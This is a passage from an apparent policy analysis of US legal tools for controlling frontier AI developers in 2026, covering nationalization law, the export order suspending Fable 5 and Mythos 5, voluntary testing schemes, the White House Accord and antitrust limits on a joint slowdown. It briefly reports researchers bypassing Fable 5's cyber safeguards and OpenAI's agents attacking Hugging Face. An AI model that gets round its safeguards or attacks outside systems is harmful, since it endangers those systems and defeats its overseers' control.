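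The ruling is not final. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of early December, neither a decision on the request nor an appeal to the Supreme Court had been reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a full-court rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

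### Minority stakes and golden shares

Unlike a customer, who has only a contract, a shareholder has a continuing interest in a company and sometimes a vote. In August 2025, without a new statute, the US government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company. Of this, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and $3.2 billion from a Pentagon programme for secure chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

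The CHIPS Act lets the Commerce Department fund chip manufacturing but does not expressly mention buying shares, so the legal basis for the government's purchase of Intel shares was open to question. A successful challenge was less likely because Intel, the company with the most obvious reason to sue, had signed the agreement. CHIPS Act money would not be available for a frontier developer that makes no chips.

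Title III of the DPA could also provide authority to buy shares. The Pentagon relied on it in July 2025 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a company that mines and processes rare earths. To buy shares in a frontier developer this way, the president would have to show a shortfall that private investment would not make up in time. That would be difficult to show if investors already fund the company generously. Congress would therefore need to provide money, and probably express authority, for a general programme of buying shares in AI developers.

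A golden share gives its holder special vetoes, regardless of the share's value. President Trump obtained one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of allowing Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. It lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or transferring production abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let a government veto publishing model weights or building data centres in particular countries.

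The US Steel arrangement relied on section 721 of the DPA, which does not expire with most of the Act. Section 721 lets the president block foreign acquisitions that threaten national security, and lets a committee of officials known as CFIUS negotiate conditions for approving them. CFIUS can also review some smaller foreign investments in companies with critical technology, for example if the investor gains a board seat or access to secret technical information. A developer that needs approval for such an investment might agree to a golden share. If a developer has only American investors, CFIUS has nothing to review, and Congress would have to pass a law to impose a golden share.

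### Controlling stakes

The US government has held majority stakes in large companies, but mostly when they were close to collapse. In 2009 the Treasury took about 61 per cent of General Motors in the company's bankruptcy, using money from the bank rescue law that Congress passed in October 2008. A healthy AI developer does not need a rescue, so the government would have to buy shares at a price their owners accept, and no existing fund for AI is nearly large enough for that.

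A second obstacle is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which bars an agency from acquiring a corporation "to act as an agency" unless a law specifically authorizes the acquisition. The Treasury could argue that a commercial company does not become an agency just because the government owns most of its shares. That argument would be weaker if officials wanted the company to run a national AI project.

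The government also can't safely demand shares in return for help unless a statute allows it. In 2008, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and required a stake of nearly 80 per cent. A federal trial court ruled in 2015 that the Fed had no legal power to take the shares, but awarded no damages because the shareholders would probably have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court overturned the decision in 2017, ruling that the claim belonged to AIG and not to the shareholders who had sued, without deciding whether the Fed had the power to take the shares. A developer that gave up shares in exchange for a contract or permit could raise the same question.

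Government control of an AI company would also bring legal duties. In 1995, the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger rail company, was part of the government where constitutional rights were concerned, because the government had created it and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. An AI company under similar control might have to treat its users according to constitutional limits that do not apply to private companies.

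### Seizure and the steel case

Full nationalization means the government takes the company whether or not its owners agree. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman.

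Justice Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. No statute authorized the seizure. Two laws allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. The Court also rejected Truman's argument that his role as commander in chief gave him enough authority to seize private factories at home.

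Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which ties the president's power to what Congress has done. That power is strongest when Congress has authorized the president's action and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.

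A president who seized a frontier developer today by executive order alone would be in a weak legal position. A court could treat the lapse of the DPA's requisition power in 1953 as a decision by Congress against seizure. At best, the president would be in the zone of twilight, and *Youngstown* would be a precedent against taking over a domestic industry.

Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, one of the laws mentioned in *Youngstown*, still exists. It lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and a court would have to decide whether it covers model weights or cloud services. Even if the court read the section broadly, the government could only run a facility to produce what it needs. Keeping the company permanently would require a new act of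 Congress.

### The cost of a takeover

Even if a valid statute authorized the government to take property, it would still have to pay. Under the Fifth Amendment, private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Just compensation is normally the fair market value at the time of the taking, measured by the owner's loss, not the government's gain. The government can pay afterwards, as long as the owner has a reliable way to claim the money.

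The government must also pay for a temporary takeover. When the army took over a laundry in the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of its building and machines. Two years later, it held that the government had to cover operating losses caused by its own decisions while it controlled a coal mine. A developer's customers could move to a competitor within days of a seizure, so even a short takeover might be expensive.

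Model weights and training methods are probably property too, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. If officials copied a developer's weights, the developer would still have its own copy but might lose much of the weights' value, which depends on secrecy. The Court also held that Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after a law set out how the government could use and disclose it. Congress could similarly reduce the compensation owed to developers by requiring them to share technical information as a condition of a licence, although demanding the weights themselves would be a much more severe condition.

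Buying a whole company would be very expensive. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares it sold were only part of the company, but they cost more than twice the Pentagon's 2027 budget request for all DPA activities.

The government usually owes no compensation for weaker measures. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but a company generally has no property right in contracts it has not yet won. Regulation that reduces a company's value also rarely counts as a taking. To decide whether it does, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The Takings Clause therefore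 gives officials a financial reason to control a developer through contracts and regulation before they consider buying or seizing it.

### Soft nationalization or a state project

That incentive supports the view that the United States is more likely to adopt soft nationalization, in which the state gains more control over private AI companies without fully owning them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who make this argument in their 2024 essay *Soft Nationalization*, expect the government to combine measures such as security requirements, oversight and contracts as its concerns grow, and to turn to full nationalization only as a last resort. Private companies already have the staff, chips and investors, and a takeover could damage the industry that gives the country its lead.

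In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argues that officials will not leave a technology of decisive military importance to a start-up once they understand what it can do, and that private companies alone cannot protect their models from foreign intelligence services. He compares the likely change in attitude to the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when governments quickly adopted measures that had seemed unthinkable.

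The disagreement is partly about terminology. Aschenbrenner allows for a project that works through contracts or a joint venture, much as the Pentagon works with aircraft manufacturers, and Cheng and Katzke could call the same arrangement soft nationalization. The substantive disagreement is over who would direct the research and decide when to use the results.

Events in 2026 fit the softer prediction better. When the Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, it tried a contract term, then threats, then exclusion. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed federal oversight rather than public ownership. But neither event tests Aschenbrenner's claim very well, because the Pentagon had other suppliers and the July attack was far less alarming than the crisis he has in mind.

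Needing a statute would not necessarily stop a frightened government. In 2008, Congress approved $700 billion for the bank rescue within two weeks of receiving the Treasury's proposal. In 1946, it gave the federal government a near-monopoly on producing the material for nuclear weapons, though the government already owned the main plants. Taking over a frontier AI developer would be harder in one respect. A government could acquire the developer's model weights and data centres by law, but it would have to persuade the researchers and other staff not to resign.

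## Export controls on chips and models

Controlling a developer's exports costs the government far less than buying or seizing the company. The main export control law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning civilian products that also have military or similar uses. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act (DPA), ECRA has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations.

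### How the system works

BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each type a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on that number and the destination. AI chips are on the list if they exceed certain performance limits. American products that are not on the list are still subject to rules about who receives them and what they will be used for (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

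Exporters need a licence to supply specified items to the foreign companies and other organisations named on the Entity List. End-use rules restrict exports by purpose rather than by named buyer. They cover exports for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons and, since 2021, for the military intelligence services of certain countries.

BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company that a particular activity now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has used these letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, including one sent to Nvidia in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters have usually concerned specific trading partners and often preceded a public rule.

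If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The reasoning is that an engineer who learns how to make something can take the knowledge home. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign persons. If a French engineer on a temporary visa studies controlled design files in California, the employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the files to France.

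### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

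On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

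The letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also says researchers at CAISI, the government's model-testing office,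 examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June he withdrew it for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

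The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. Because the two sides negotiated privately, other developers cannot tell what Commerce would have accepted from them.

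### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is the part of ECRA that deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. The text, as published by FindLaw, expressly lets Commerce impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required for export", which supports the use of a letter. But this power covers only technology that the government has identified under the same section, through an interagency process that includes public comment.

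According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. This is a good answer for an ordinary "is informed" letter under the end-use rules but a weaker one for section 4817. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist so that it can act before a slow process ends, but it would still have to show that someone had identified the technology.

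The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can require a licence by letter where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to such a use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but says the firm knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

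The government's best reply is that a Chinese or Russian agency could open an account through a front company in a friendly country, and a developer unable to check nationality would not notice. That could justify restrictions on customers Anthropic could not identify. It is a much weaker argument for restricting the company's foreign employees, whose identities Anthropic knows.

Even if both provisions apply, Commerce can require a licence only for exports, re-exports or transfers. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

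| What counts as the export | Who would be affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can reach them, and data centres abroad | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who obtain dangerous technical information | Most answers contain nothing that the rules control |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

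Model weights fit the export control regulations best. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models on the control list, but in May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The regulations could in principle also cover a model's answers, because they define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some answers could meet that definition. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any such answers or items.

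The order therefore depends on treating use of the model as a release of its technology. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the opposite view, because they do not treat remote access to cloud software as an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power. The evidence is modest, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already claims.

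Commerce could argue that access to a frontier model is different because a competitor can copy some of its abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive for a single user asking ordinary questions, but less so for an organised campaign of millions of queries. However, BIS could have restricted such campaigns without barring every foreigner.

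The regulations also exempt "published" software and technology, meaning software and technology made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence seems weak while Anthropic keeps the weights secret, but it gets stronger the more broadly Commerce defines a release. If Commerce insists that using Fable 5 amounts to receiving the model's technology, then Anthropic had already released that technology to any member of the public who wanted an account. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

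Relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would have avoided part of the problem, since the Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But the government would have had to deal with the law's exemption for informational materials.

No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, claiming that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later the government lifted the order, which removed most of the reason for a ruling. Future challenges will also be hard to bring, because ECRA exempts export decisions from the judicial review provisions that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Challengers would need to argue that Commerce acted entirely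 outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

### The argument over the order

In the government's defence, stopping access first and resolving the technical dispute afterwards is the cautious course if officials believe that a bypass could give foreign attackers powerful hacking tools. Export law has always covered software and intangible technology, as the export lawyer Loveless (2026) points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Anthropic had also said that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

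Critics reply that the government treated similar models differently. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. He also notes that Hegseth, still in dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, publicly celebrated the order. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can rule out that Commerce acted out of hostility, though this evidence does not prove it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd to keep American models from the British while favouring exports of advanced chips to China.

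On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House responded by sending Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The members asked what evidence Commerce had of a military intelligence risk, whether other available models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

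At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme in the president's June order. Companies may therefore be less free to decline than the scheme's wording suggests.

The Atlantic Council proposes that BIS restrict a deployed model only after CAISI has made a written finding based on published criteria. The government would notify Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit alone would not have shortened the June shutdown, which ended sooner. The written finding would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have contested the finding.

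### Chips as an indirect control on development

Export controls on chips let the government influence AI development before a model exists. A developer that cannot get enough chips must train smaller models or take longer. Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and in 2023 it tightened the limits after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them.

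How much these rules restrict exports depends on the licences BIS grants. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026. The records show that by 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

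If Tencent's chips were all H200s and ran at half their peak speed for 90 days, they would supply about 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP for AI training, almost six times California's compute threshold.

But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had also discouraged its own developers from buying H200s, to increase demand for Chinese chips. The records therefore show how much Commerce was willing to allow, but they don't measure the computing power Chinese developers gained.

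A Chinese developer can also rent restricted chips in a data centre outside China, and controls on shipments to China do not prevent this. On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to address this loophole. The rule has a strong legal basis if it attaches conditions to the export of the chips, for example by requiring an overseas data centre to refuse certain customers. If it treats the rental as an export, it faces the same objection as the order on Fable 5.

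Enforcement has been uneven. BIS added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and at least mid-July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. On 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025.

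The Megaspeed affair, and reports that US officials suspected one of its former executives, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence, strengthened support in Congress for new limits. Lawmakers want to attach them to the annual defense bill for 2027, which Congress regards as essential and nearly always passes. They have drawn on several existing bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act, in the updated form that Lau and colleagues describe, would stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, with no end date.
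- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that officials can detect smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would put pressure on allied countries to adopt matching controls on the equipment used to make chips.

The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. As of 1 December, lawmakers were still revising the wording. An outright ban would remove Commerce's discretion to approve sales like those in Mast's records. Location checks would help only if BIS had the staff to follow up on suspicious results. Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

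Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese developers is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap with American developers has narrowed since the controls began, and that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and publish them openly. They cite OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, where Chinese open models handled about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. That figure mostly measures popularity, which can reflect a low price rather than superior capability. The narrowing gap is stronger evidence, but it does not show how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with unlimited chips. Some of them also had access to rented or smuggled chips.

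### What export controls cannot do

Export controls are weakest against openly published models. Once a developer has put a model's weights online without restrictions, the regulations generally no longer cover them, because published software is exempt. Even without the exemption, enforcement would be nearly impossible. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that officials track exported goods through physical inventories and serial numbers, while anyone can copy a file. BIS could in theory send the developer a letter before publication, when the weights are still secret and clearly subject to the rules, but the developer might argue that publishing software is protected speech.

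The United States also cannot control models that foreign developers build and publish themselves. The day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Any company can download the model and run it on its own hardware. A control on an American model therefore works only while foreign customers lack an adequate substitute.

ECRA also largely does not cover training inside the United States. If a company trains a model on chips in Texas and gives access to the weights only to citizens and permanent residents, it exports nothing, so BIS cannot use ECRA to make it test the model, report on it or stop training. BIS has some influence over companies that employ foreign researchers, because sharing controlled weights or methods with them could require a licence, to which BIS can attach conditions. Graylin and Rosenwasser report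 that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born. Many of these people are citizens or permanent residents, so a ban on foreign nationals would have a smaller effect than the paper's conclusion that it would exclude most of the developers' engineers.

Export controls are also limited in governing use at home. In June, Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. If developers can reliably check nationality, they could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. A model that officials considered too dangerous for the rest of the world would then stay on sale in the United States.

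## Voluntary testing, company pledges and antitrust law

No federal law entitles the US government to test a frontier model before a company releases it in the United States, so recent administrations have asked companies for access. In July 2023, seven leading companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year, access to major new models before and after release.

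These agreements have led to testing. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results, which covered biological and cyber capabilities. In 2025, CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to continue taking part.

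### Executive Order 14409

President Trump added a second scheme, which concerns cybersecurity. His order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four steps:

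1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government to assess a model it is still developing. If the model meets the threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
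4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, which may follow. They are also a maximum, so a developer could offer less. An unsigned draft of the order allowed for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

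Because the threshold measures capability, a developer cannot avoid designation by training a dangerous model with less compute. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted the order to require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as cyber risks. The order expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

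The order gives CAISI no named role. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA's director decides which models qualify. CAISI's agreements with developers therefore remain useful for risks that the benchmark omits.

The order also set a deadline of 2 July for a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software vulnerabilities. It does not require the agencies to publish the benchmark, the threshold or the framework for developers, so outsiders have little means of checking the agencies' progress. They also cannot enforce the deadlines, because the order gives nobody a right to sue if an agency misses one.

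### Why companies take part

A developer that stays out of the scheme faces no penalty under the order. However, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a developer could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, obtaining federal cybersecurity resources and becoming a trusted partner.

The government also has stronger powers, as the June export order and the DPA threat against Anthropic showed, so a developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider what officials might do if it declines. The law firm Jones Walker describes the DPA threat as probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history, which seems exaggerated because the government never issued the order.

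A public promise can also have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. The agency has long used this power against companies that break their privacy promises. A first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine, but a company that violates the order can be fined heavily. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

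The FTC could use the same reasoning against a developer that advertises an outside audit it never commissioned. It would have more difficulty acting on a vague promise to take safety seriously, or a promise that made no difference to customers. It cannot use deception law to make a company promise anything, and strict enforcement might lead companies to promise less. Developers with public shareholders, such as Anthropic, also risk liability under securities law if they mislead investors about safety.

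### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump ordered agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. On 3 December, they and administration officials set dates for each, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

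| Layer | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
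| Independent board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure the company acts on them | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard notes that there is no common testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

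On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. When Trump announced the Force, nothing the government had released gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

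At a meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Michael is responsible for building a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Some developers may hesitate to report incidents to him voluntarily because of his part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

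Kupor has suggested a stricter arrangement, in which independent auditors report to company boards and officials can verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He said of companies' own reports, "We're not just going to sit around and wait" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The Force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it would have to rely on other agencies' powers or a new law.

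### Whether companies keep their pledges

None of the accord's dates had passed by early December, so the best evidence comes from earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score 16 companies on the commitments that the Biden White House obtained. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores suggest that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies kept their promises, but they do not prove that the companies broke them, because a company can protect its weights well without explaining how.

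Promises tied to a date or a release are easier to check. Google promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model's documentation. Google said this was because the release was experimental. xAI said it would finish its safety framework by May 2025 but published it in August.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed other development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. That went further than any pledge. But a company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, so some people in the industry want developers to slow down together.

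### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access to its systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and it raises little antitrust concern because it requires no agreement between competitors. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have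 to pass safety checks before its developer continued. Companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would extend coordination to non-democratic countries, with inspections.

The second step could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal without examining their effects, including price fixing and "naked" output restrictions, whose only purpose is to produce less. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to train fewer or weaker models could look like an output restriction because it would delay better products for customers.

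Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors justify a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would face the same objection.

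Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some coordination would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption to begin giving the public confidence in their safety.

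The plaintiffs must first show that the companies made an agreement. Executives can endorse the same idea on the same day without committing their companies to a common plan. The Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an agreement rather than parallel behaviour. Altman's reply is ambiguous because it could refer to work OpenAI does alone. The July statement is also weak evidence to the extent that it asks for government action, since antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly lobby for a law.

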